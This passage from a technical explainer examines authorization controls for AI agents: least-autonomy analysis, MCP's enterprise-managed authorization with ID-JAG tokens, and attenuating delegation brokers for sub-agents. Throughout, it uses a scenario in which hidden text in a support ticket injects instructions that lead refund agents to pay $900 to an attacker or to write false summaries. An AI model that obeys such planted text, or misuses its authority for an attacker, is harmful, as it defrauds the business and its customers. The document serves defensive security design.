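Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the shop adds an agent called "Approvals", which reads a summary of each case and approves or rejects refunds over 100 dollars. "Refunds" writes the summaries and can't approve anything, while "Approvals" can't pay anyone. Despite this division of duties, the hidden text in a ticket could make "Refunds" write a false summary, which might lead "Approvals" to approve the 900 dollars.

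Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations from a list of permissions, before anything goes wrong. The July 2026 paper calls the goal *least autonomy*, meaning that a company should limit what agents can do through one another as well as what each can do directly. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, then teams, then individual resources, and labels the sensitive ones.
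2. A formula gives the distance between any two resources. Resources in different divisions are further apart than resources in the same team.
3. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the arrow only if the agents' permissions span at least a minimum distance, θ, which the company chooses.
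4. Each agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.
5. The method flags agents whose effective autonomy spans too great a distance, arrows that nobody authorized, and certain risky combinations. One such combination is an agent that can influence whoever approves its access.

The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

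where D is the depth in the tree of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If the lowest shared branch is one level higher, the distance is four times as large, before any difference in sensitivity.

Parisel's worked example includes a pair of agents similar to the shop's. A requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and approves or refuses a release. The requester can also write a market-risk report in the finance department, and the decider can read a deployment policy in engineering. The lowest branch that contains both is at depth 1, and F is 1.75. The distance is therefore 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22, which equals the chosen θ, so the arrow stays. Each agent is well within its individual limit of 0.5, but the method flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision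 about its own access.

The minimum distance can cause the method to miss a requester that writes the evidence for its own approval. If the decider had no access to engineering, the greatest distance between what the requester writes and what the decider reads would be about 0.05, so the method would drop the arrow and flag nothing. It could miss "Refunds" and "Approvals" for the same reason, because both work in customer service.

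A lower θ would catch such pairs but also connect many more agents, and Parisel has no field data on how many of the resulting warnings would be false alarms. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so reading a record counts the same as deleting it.

Any analysis of this kind needs an accurate list of what each agent can do. Separate identities make such a list possible, but in Entra, a list compiled only from the agents' own records would omit every inherited permission.

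## Enterprise-managed authorization: the company identity provider decides which applications an agent may reach

Entra can withhold tokens only for services that rely on Entra. Many applications an office agent uses, such as Slack or Figma, belong to other companies that run their own authorization servers. An employee usually connects an agent to one of these applications by signing in to it and clicking "allow" on a consent screen. The application then issues a token directly to the agent's software.

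*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) points out that the company's identity provider has no view of this connection, even if the employee uses that provider to log in to both applications. If 200 employees each connect an agent to five applications, they create 1,000 separate grants, and nobody at the company has a list of them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an administrator has to withdraw a departing employee's access at each service. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

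Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an extension to MCP through which a company's identity provider controls which applications an agent may reach. An administrator approves an application once, and employees' agents connect to it without a separate consent screen.

### A stable extension on an unfinished draft

The MCP project declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. It relies on a new kind of token, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed claims. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is still drafting the ID-JAG specification. The draft's name for the general pattern is Cross App Access, which is also the name of Okta's product. Parecki works at Okta, and Campbell works at Ping Identity, which also sells identity software.

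Revision 04 of the draft dates from 21 May 2026 and was still the newest in late October. It was due to expire on 22 November, because IETF drafts expire after six months unless a new revision replaces them. Expiry doesn't stop existing software from working, but the draft is not yet a standard. *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), from WorkOS, which sells an authorization server that supports the ID-JAG, warns that the names of the ID-JAG's claims could still change.

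According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, supports it too. Seven companies had adopted it for their MCP servers: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack and others were working on it. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, so those that supported the extension at launch were a very small share.

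The evidence so far mostly shows that the token exchange works. The original Model Context Protocol proposal cites a complete test implementation, and a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* connected 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. Neither source measures whether agents end up with less access than before.

### From Dana's sign-in to a refund token

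Suppose the shop's payment service belongs to another company, which offers its refund tool through an MCP server. Dana, who works in customer support, uses the refund agent. Dana can already sign in to both the agent's application and the payment service through the shop's identity provider. The shop's administrator has also approved the application to issue refunds on behalf of support staff. The application gets its access token as follows:

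1. Dana signs in to the agent's application. The identity provider gives the application an identity assertion, a signed statement of who has signed in.
2. The application sends the assertion back to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for the payment company, with a scope that covers refunds.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy, which can depend on Dana's role and groups. If the policy allows the connection, it returns an ID-JAG.
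4. The application presents the ID-JAG to the payment company's authorization server and proves its own identity with a credential registered there.
5. The authorization server checks the ID-JAG, finds Dana's account and issues an access token.
6. The application calls the refund tool with the access token.

Dana takes part only in step 1. The application can't send Dana's identity assertion to the payment company, because the assertion is meant only for the application. The ID-JAG is meant for the payment company's authorization server, which can issue an access token based on it. The refund tool accepts only the access token.

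The ID-JAG for Dana's refund agent would contain these main claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Value for Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (*iss*) | Who signed the ID-JAG | The shop's identity provider |
| Subject (*sub*) | The user | Dana |
| Audience (*aud*) | The authorization server that may accept it | The payment company's |
| Client (*client_id*) | The application that may use it | The refund agent's application |
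| Expiry (*exp*) | When it stops being valid | Five minutes after issue |
| Scope (*scope*) | The permitted class of operations | *refunds.write* |
| Authorization details (*authorization_details*) | Finer limits on the operations | None |

The scope and authorization details are optional. The audience claim stops the payment company from using Dana's ID-JAG at Dana's email service, which would reject a grant addressed to someone else. The client claim makes a stolen ID-JAG harder to use, because the thief would also need the application's credential at the payment company.

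Both companies can refuse the connection, but at different points:

| Point in the process | Who can refuse | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Identity provider | Dana fails a login check |
| Request for the ID-JAG | Identity provider | Dana's group has no access, or policy requires a stronger login |
| Request for the access token | Payment company's authorization server | It doesn't trust the issuer, a claim is wrong, or its own policy forbids the access |
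| Refund call | Payment company's MCP server | The token has expired or lacks the scope, or the refund breaks one of the service's own rules |

Either authorization server can also grant fewer scopes than the application requested. Entra issued the access token itself for its agent identities, but here the payment company issues the token, so it can refuse the agent access even if the shop has approved it.

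### Mistakes the receiving company can make

The payment company now has to trust another company's claims about who Dana is and what the agent may do. WorkOS notes that the draft doesn't specify how the two companies establish this trust, so each receiving company has to build or buy a way to do it.

Anthropic gives developers nine checks to run on each assertion and explains some of the ways they can fail. For example, a check can fail if it compares only the start of the issuer's address. In a beta option, Claude issues the assertions, and customers' issuer addresses differ only in an identifier at the end, so a partial comparison would accept users from another company.

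Matching users by email address is another risk, because whoever runs an identity provider can make it assert any address. An attacker could register their own identity provider for a workspace they control and have it assert Dana's address. If the payment company searched all its customers for that address, it might give the attacker access to Dana's account. Anthropic therefore tells developers to search only the workspace that trusts the issuer, and to match users by email only if the service has verified the address or the workspace has verified its domain.

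The authorization server also has to take the scope from the ID-JAG rather than from the application's request. In Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, which documents a Python library, when a tool refuses a call for lack of scope, the application automatically gets a new ID-JAG and requests a token with both the old scope and the missing one. The example server grants only what the ID-JAG contains, so the new token includes the missing scope only if the identity provider has approved it. A server that granted whatever the application requested would extend the agent's access without anyone's approval.

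Implementers disagree on whether an application may use an ID-JAG more than once. The draft by Parecki and colleagues allows an application to present the same one again when its access token expires. Under Anthropic's guidance and the Python documentation, servers should accept each ID-JAG only once, so that a stolen copy is useless after the first exchange. WorkOS warns that this will break applications that reuse them. Claude gets a new ID-JAG each time, so it works under either rule.

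### How quickly access ends

If the shop withdraws the refund agent's approval, the identity provider stops issuing ID-JAGs for it, and no one has to change the payment company's settings. Anthropic notes that access tokens a service has already issued stay valid after an employee's removal. The Model Context Protocol documentation claims that revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients", but this is true only of new ID-JAGs.

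Under the draft's rules, the longest possible delay is therefore roughly

longest delay = lifetime of the ID-JAG + lifetime of the access token

because the application could receive an ID-JAG just before the withdrawal and exchange it just before it expires. With a five-minute ID-JAG, the delay depends almost entirely on the access token:

| Lifetime of the access token | Source of the figure | Longest delay |
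|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Example in the Python documentation | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | Anthropic's example of a short lifetime | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 24 hours | Example in the IETF draft | 24 hours 5 minutes |

The payment company could end access sooner by cancelling the token, but it doesn't learn through the ID-JAG exchange that the shop has withdrawn its approval.

Short token lifetimes create no extra work for the employee, since the application renews its access without a new login. According to Anthropic's announcement, administrators can therefore shorten them. However, the payment company's authorization server sets the lifetime of its tokens, so the shop's administrator can shorten it only if the payment company offers that setting.

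Parecki and colleagues also recommend that the authorization server not issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens. With a refresh token from the payment company, the agent could keep renewing its access there without the identity provider's approval.

### Approval for a whole group

Consent screens are a weak safeguard if employees rarely read them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* warns of "consent fatigue", which resembles the approval fatigue among Claude Code's testers. An administrator who reviews each application once probably has more time than an employee and knows the company's rules better.

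However, the employee loses a chance to object. With a consent screen, Dana might notice that a tool for summarising complaints would get permission to issue refunds, and decline. WorkOS considers this trade-off acceptable for companies but notes that anyone who relied on the consent screen to catch excessive permissions can no longer do so.

Automatic connection can also give agents access that nobody needs. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the work of authorizing each server "keeps most of them switched off". For least privilege, this was partly an advantage. Suppose the shop approves refund access for all 200 employees in its support group, but only 20 ever issue a refund. With separate consent, probably only those 20 would have connected the payment service. With automatic connection, the other 180 employees' agents can issue refunds too, and hidden text in a ticket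 could make any of those agents issue one. The shop can avoid this by creating a smaller group for refunds, but someone has to keep that group up to date.

An administrator's refusal also stops an agent only if the agent has no other way to connect. The draft lets an agent fall back to an ordinary consent screen when it can't get a token through the identity provider. Anthropic lets administrators require that a particular application connect to Claude only through the identity provider, but that setting doesn't cover other companies' agents. To block those agents, the payment company would have to turn off ordinary consent for the shop's accounts.

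The consent screen will also remain for some software. Parecki and colleagues recommend the ID-JAG only for applications that can keep a credential secret. A program that runs entirely on an employee's laptop often can't, because anyone who controls the laptop can read the program's files.

In the beta option where Claude issues the assertion, the shop's identity provider doesn't make the decision. Anthropic says the assertion confirms that the user currently belongs to the customer's Claude organisation but contains no information about groups. The payment company therefore can't use it to tell a support employee from someone in marketing, and would have to use its own records instead.

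### What happens after the approval

The identity provider decides whether Dana's agent may connect to the payment service and with which scopes, but it takes no part in the calls that follow. WorkOS quotes the extension's warning that the identity provider's visibility "does not extend to the actual MCP traffic".

The "one auditable trail across every connector" promised in the Model Context Protocol announcement is a record of access decisions. The shop's identity provider would record that Dana's application got an ID-JAG for refunds at 9:00, but not how many refunds the agent then issued. The payment company would log the refunds, and the shop would need to get those logs or record the calls itself.

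A gateway could record them. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, describes an open-source gateway that exchanges the tokens for agents that don't support the extension. Posta and Kobler work at Solo.io, and Pathan, who works at Okta, contributed the feature. The agent's tool calls also pass through the gateway, so a company could check each call there, as AWS's gateway does with Cedar rules. But the gateway holds the application's credentials for both authorization servers, so an attacker who took it over could request tokens for any user whose sign-in assertion the gateway had.

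The ID-JAG also identifies the application more clearly than the agent. If the agents "Refunds" and "Deliveries" run in the same application, their ID-JAGs have the same client claim, even if each agent has its own record in a directory such as Entra. The draft has an optional claim for an agent that acts for the user, but leaves the rules for that claim to later extensions.

### One scope for every refund

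Dana's application gets an access token with the scope *refunds.write* at 9:00. At 9:10 the agent opens the ticket with the hidden text and requests a $900 refund to another account. As in the original example, the token passes every check, and the payment company pays unless it has its own rule about amounts or accounts.

The configuration in this example is correct. The administrator meant support staff to issue refunds, and the scope permits exactly that. The identity provider made its decision before the agent read the ticket.

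The shop's administrator can't fix this by writing a narrower scope, because the payment company defines the scopes its service recognises. If the company offers only *refunds.write*, the administrator can permit all refunds or none. The IdP can leave out whole scopes, but it can't divide one. The draft's example of an AI agent has only two scopes, *agent.read* and *agent.write*, for everything the outside tool does.

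A scope for refunds under 200 dollars would have the same weakness as the fixed limit in AWS's refund rule, and a separate scope for each order isn't practical.

### Authorization details for a single refund

The ID-JAG can also contain authorization details, which are structured limits on what the application may do. They use the OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests. The draft's example limits an application to reading a chat service's channels and messages. If the payment company supported details for refunds, the application could request something like this:

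```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "4417",
  "max_total": "120.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "destination": "original_payment_account"
}]
```

The field names are invented, and the payment company would have to define its own. The limits would then take effect in four steps:

1. The application requests an ID-JAG with these details.
2. The identity provider compares them with the administrator's policy. It can accept, change or remove them.
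3. The payment company's authorization server makes its own decision and attaches the details it accepts to the access token.
4. The payment service compares every refund with those details and refuses any that doesn't match.

Step 4 is essential because the details have no effect unless the service checks them. As with ScopeGate, ordinary code should take the values from the order records, because a model that had read the ticket might request authority to send 900 dollars to the attacker. The identity provider has no order records, so it couldn't detect that the request was wrong. At most, it could apply a general rule, such as a limit of 500 dollars for support staff.

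With a service that enforces the details, the results would be:

| What the token permits | 120 dollars to the paying account | 900 dollars to another account |
|---|---|---|
| Any refund (*refunds.write*) | Paid | Paid |
| Details from the order records | Paid | Refused |
| Details from a model misled by the ticket | Refused | Paid |

The honest refund fails in the last row because the misled model has asked for authority to pay a different account.

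An application can undo the benefit by also requesting the general refund scope. Parecki and colleagues recommend that authorization servers keep scopes and details consistent, but allow them to process the two independently. The token could then contain both *refunds.write* and the 120-dollar limit. If the payment service accepts either one alone, the agent can still refund 900 dollars. The application should leave out the general scope, and the service should treat the details as a limit on every refund.

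The example limits the total refunded rather than the amount of each call, to prevent repeated refunds. The payment service must therefore count earlier refunds under every token for that order, because the application could get a second token with the same details.

Each ticket would need its own ID-JAG and access token, which means two extra requests before the refund. The application could make both in the background, so Dana wouldn't have to do anything. Persuading the payment company to support authorization details is probably harder. The MCP project's launch announcement describes access by group and role and doesn't mention authorization details, so a shop that wants limits on individual refunds should ask the payment company which limits it enforces before relying on them.

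## Sub-agents: passing on authority that can only shrink

A token that permits only one refund protects the shop well if a single agent does all the work, but many systems divide a task among several agents. A *sub-agent* does part of a task for another agent and needs credentials for that part. The first agent can most easily supply them by sharing its own token, but this gives the sub-agent the first agent's full authority, however small its part of the task.

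Suppose Dana asks an agent called Coordinator to deal with order 4417. Coordinator delegates the refund to a second agent, Refunds, which asks a third, Reader, to summarise the customer's ticket. If all three use the same token, Reader can issue refunds although it only needs to read, and it is the agent that will read the hidden text.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) studies such handovers and tests a remedy, a broker program that issues a narrower token at each handover. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents.

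### Four threats

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. Even then, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy.** An injection makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.
- **Token theft.** An attacker copies a token and uses it from another program.
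- **Privilege escalation.** An injection makes an agent obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task requires.

They also assume that the attacker can't break the cryptography or take over the broker or the identity provider.

For comparison, they built a simple system in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what to do with it. All four attacks succeeded, as expected for a system with no protection. The review of frameworks addresses whether real systems resemble this one.

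### What LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP provide

Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from the threats and checked four widely used products against them. They ran real LangGraph code with a script in place of the model, to test the framework alone. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, two frameworks for building teams of agents, and read the July 2026 version of MCP's authorization specification.

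LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. MCP met some of them:

| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Every token traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each handover | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly or no |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | Partly or no |
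| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Partly or no |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

Three rows have two answers because the paper rates MCP twice and the ratings differ in those rows. The ratings are the paper's own reading of the specification, and the paper invites readers to check them.

MCP does better because it relies on OAuth. MCP requires each token to specify the server that may accept it, so a token stolen from one server doesn't work at another. But it doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another.

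As in the June audit of LangChain and other frameworks, the findings concern defaults, and developers can add their own checks. A good specification also doesn't guarantee good practice. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

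### Macaroons, SPIFFE and token exchange

The broker combines ideas from three existing technologies.

**Macaroons** are tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can widen. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code. The issuer has a secret key K and signs a new macaroon like this:

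s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

A holder who wants to add a restriction, such as "only order 4417", uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only order 4417")

The holder passes on the restriction and s₁ but not s₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way but can't remove the first, because that would require s₀, which nobody can feasibly compute from s₁. To check the macaroon, a service starts from K and recomputes each signature.

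The service therefore needs K, and anyone who has K can also create new macaroons. The draft specification *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) lists this as a drawback. It matters most when the service belongs to another company. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) says that a macaroon also works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a stolen copy.

**SPIFFE** (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) can help with token theft. It gives each *workload*, or running program, a short-lived cryptographic identity document that SPIFFE software replaces automatically. If a token names the workload that may use it, a service can demand proof of that identity and reject the token when another program presents it.

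The OAuth standard for **token exchange** lets a token record the whole chain of who is acting for whom, for example that "Refunds" is acting for "Coordinator", which is acting for Dana. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority. The authorization server can issue a narrower token at each exchange if someone requests it or a policy calls for it, but the standard doesn't require this.

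### How the broker passes on authority

The broker sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE-style document.
2. The user signs in through the identity provider, and the first agent gets a token that represents the user's grant.
3. When an agent delegates part of its task, it presents its token to the broker. The broker issues a new token for the sub-agent with the same restrictions and any new ones. The new token is short-lived and works only for that sub-agent.
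4. The sub-agent sends each tool call to the broker with its token. Ordinary code checks the signature, the holder's identity, whether anyone has revoked the token, and whether the call satisfies every restriction.
5. The broker adds the call and the chain of delegation to a tamper-evident log.

If A₀ is the set of actions that the user's grant permits, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets that the agents' tokens permit, then

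A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

This is attenuation, meaning that an agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The broker maintains this property from one agent to the next, and Progent maintains a similar one for a single agent over time.

Revocation also passes down the chain. If the shop revokes the token that "Refunds" holds, the token that "Refunds" gave to "Reader" stops working too, while "Coordinator" can continue. The broker checks every call, so the revocation takes effect at the next one. With the ID-JAG, by contrast, an access token that a service has already issued can keep working for hours.

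### A refund that passes through three agents

Suppose Dana's request names order 4417, and ordinary code looks up its price and the account that paid before any agent opens the ticket. The tokens could then permit the following:

| Agent | Reading | Payment | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coordinator" | All open tickets and their orders | Refunds up to 500 dollars on any order | 1 hour |
| "Refunds" | The ticket and record for order 4417 | Up to 120 dollars on order 4417, to the account that paid | 10 minutes |
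| "Reader" | The ticket for order 4417 | None | 2 minutes |

"Reader" opens the ticket, and the hidden text takes control of it. The attacker could try several things. The table compares the narrowed tokens with a single token that all three agents share and that permits any refund:

| Attempt | Shared token | Narrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Reader" requests a refund of 900 dollars | Paid | Refused, because its token permits only reading |
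| "Reader" uses a stolen copy of the token for "Refunds" | Unnecessary, because it already has the shared token | Refused, because the token works only for "Refunds" |
| "Reader" writes a false summary, and "Refunds" requests 900 dollars for another account | Paid | Refused, because the amount and the account are both wrong |
| "Reader" writes a false summary, and "Refunds" requests 120 dollars that the shop doesn't owe | Paid | Paid |

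The last attempt works because "Refunds" is authorized to make exactly that payment. Narrower tokens reduce the possible loss from 900 dollars to 120 and restrict the payment to the customer's own account, but they can't prevent an undeserved refund within those limits.

The example also goes slightly beyond what Dantuluri and Sundi tested. Their broker treats an action as a pair of a tool and a resource, such as "refund" and "order 4417". A real system would need to restrict the amount and the account as well, and to translate each tool call correctly into terms the broker can check.

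### What the simulations measured

The broker blocked the paper's test of each of the four threats, but this doesn't show that it can stop every confused deputy attack. The paper defines that threat as misuse of authority that the agent legitimately holds, and a check on authority can't stop misuse within the agent's scope. The test presumably used an action outside the scope.

The authors also made 11 direct attacks on the broker, such as removing a restriction, using an expired token and delegating a token that belonged to another agent. All 11 failed. A further attack, in which an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity used the victim's stolen token, succeeded as they expected.

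That exception could matter a lot, because frameworks often run several sub-agents in one process. If "Reader" and "Refunds" share a process, they may also share a workload identity, and then the broker couldn't tell which of them had presented a token. The shop would have to run them as separate programs to tell them apart.

The three headline numbers are impressive but tell us less than they seem to.

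None of 200,000 forged tokens worked. A random guess at a typical 256-bit signature has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right, so no realistic number of guesses would succeed. The protection against forgery comes from HMAC and keeping the key secret. The test can still catch programming errors, such as code that accepts a malformed token.

**In a simulation, a broker limited a compromised sub-agent to the actions in its sub-task, an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions.** Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment. With a shared token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions every time, because the researchers had given that token access to everything.

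Both numbers therefore follow from the design of the simulation. If the sub-tasks had contained 300 actions, the average would have been 300. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary OAuth token with a scope such as *refunds.write*, which is too broad but doesn't open every system in the company. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the size of the reduction than on the fact that a sub-agent with a narrowed token can't do any more when a company adds tools.

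In tests on a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and issuing a new token took about 5.4. These times are too short to include a trip across a network, so a company that ran the broker on a separate server would wait longer for each call, though probably still much less than it waits for the model. According to the paper, the main burden will likely be running the broker and the identity system.

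The tested broker is a demonstration program of about 160 lines, which VotalAI hasn't released. The results don't measure the product LLM Shield, which limits agents' access through roles and attributes instead. The tests also didn't connect the broker to any of the frameworks or use a real model, so they don't show how often a narrow token would stop a sub-agent from finishing legitimate work. This matters because the filters in Redpanda's experiment prevented nearly all the failures but also blocked some permitted tasks.

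### Choosing what each sub-agent may do

In every simulation, the program started with the set of actions the sub-task required. In a real system, someone or something has to work out those actions at each handover before the broker can enforce a good limit. Progent, MiniScope and PAuth try to solve the same problem for a single agent.

If "Coordinator" chooses the limits itself and opens the ticket before it delegates, the hidden text could lead it to give "Refunds" authority to pay 450 dollars to the attacker's account. "Coordinator" may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars, so the new token would be a valid narrowing and the broker would issue it. The refund would then pass every check. Progent has the same weakness when an injection narrows a policy to the attacker's payment.

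The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code set the limits from the order records, or by delegating before any agent reads the ticket. Neither works for a request such as "handle the next ticket", because the shop can't know which order or action is involved until something has read the ticket. In that case, "Reader" could return only an order number and a choice from a fixed list, much as in FIDES, and code could then look up the rest.

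*AGENTCAP* (2026) adds rules that an operator can write in advance. Each rule sets which type of agent may delegate to which other type and how long the delegation chain may get. For example, the shop could forbid "Reader" from delegating to anyone. Such rules are much coarser than a limit on one refund, but nobody has to predict the task to write them.

Even well-chosen limits on each token don't limit the total across tokens. "Coordinator" might ask two sub-agents to refund order 4417, perhaps because the first was slow to answer. Each would hold a valid token for 120 dollars, so together they could refund 240. As with the ID-JAG's authorization details, the payment service would have to track the total refunded for the order across all tokens.

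Permissions can also be risky in combination, as with agents in Entra. According to *Bounded Agents*, existing OAuth delegation can't stop an agent from using two permissions together, or make a later permission depend on what the agent has already done. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge. An agent that receives tokens from two others could end up with a combination of permissions that neither of them had, even though each delegation chain only narrowed permissions.

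### Delegation without a central broker

The broker has to issue every new token, so no agent can delegate while it is down. Niyikiza, who works at a company called Tenuo, proposes tokens that agents can narrow for themselves without contacting a server. The proposal is an IETF draft. For the refund, it would work roughly like this:

1. The shop's authorization server issues a token to "Coordinator". The token lists the tools it may call and the permitted argument values, in the format of Rich Authorization Requests.
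2. "Coordinator" writes a narrower token for "Refunds", signs it with its own private key and includes a fingerprint of the original token. The new token also contains the public key that belongs to "Refunds".
3. "Refunds" calls the refund tool with the whole chain of tokens and signs the call with its private key, which proves that the token is its own.
4. The payment service checks every signature, confirms that each token is no broader than the one before, and compares the call with the limits in the last one.

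The payment service needs only the authorization server's public key to begin these checks. Unlike the secret key for macaroons, a public key can't create tokens, so the shop can safely give it to another company. The draft also covers limits on amounts and accounts, which the broker's pairs of tools and resources leave out.

The drawback is that a service that checks a chain without contacting anyone can't learn that the shop has just revoked a token. It would need either very short token lifetimes or a separate source of revocations, which brings back some of the dependence on a server. *AGENTCAP* is stricter and checks every step of the chain for revocation on each verification, without relying on earlier results.

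### The IETF drafts

The IETF has no finished standard for this kind of delegation. The June 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it. The draft is an individual submission, meaning no IETF working group has adopted it. Niyikiza has asked members of the OAuth working group whether they consider the problem part of the group's job.

Several other drafts make similar proposals. *Agent Delegation Chain*, from September, also lets agents narrow tokens offline, and states that it is meant to converge with Niyikiza's proposal. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in a web request header. Each link must narrow the scope and may not outlast its parent, and the service rejects the whole chain if any link breaks the rules. That draft expires in March 2027.

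Other proposals would change less. A July draft by Sweeney combines existing mechanisms without a new token format, keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents, and lets revocation pass down the chain. Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, add a verifiable record of each handover to ordinary access tokens. They work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, so the idea has some support from large companies, but their March version would have expired in September without a renewal. A broader draft on agent authentication and authorization, by Kasselman (2026) and others, was due to expire on 3 December.

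A company that builds on one of these formats today may have to change it later. The main ideas look safer to adopt because several drafts share them: each handover should narrow authority, and the service should check the whole chain.

### NIST's project

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone else, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. They listed SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards that a demonstration project might use. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a NIST talk about the feedback.

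NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to run the project. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". In November the page still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback continuously, but the page has no project description yet. The project is supposed to produce a practical guide with example systems that NCCoE builds from commercial technology.

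In its August post on agent identity, NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, another specification in development, as a possible way to narrow authority along a chain of agents. NIST followed the post in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

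The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The project could therefore help the shop with "Coordinator", "Refunds" and "Reader", but probably not with an unknown customer's agent that asks the shop for a refund.
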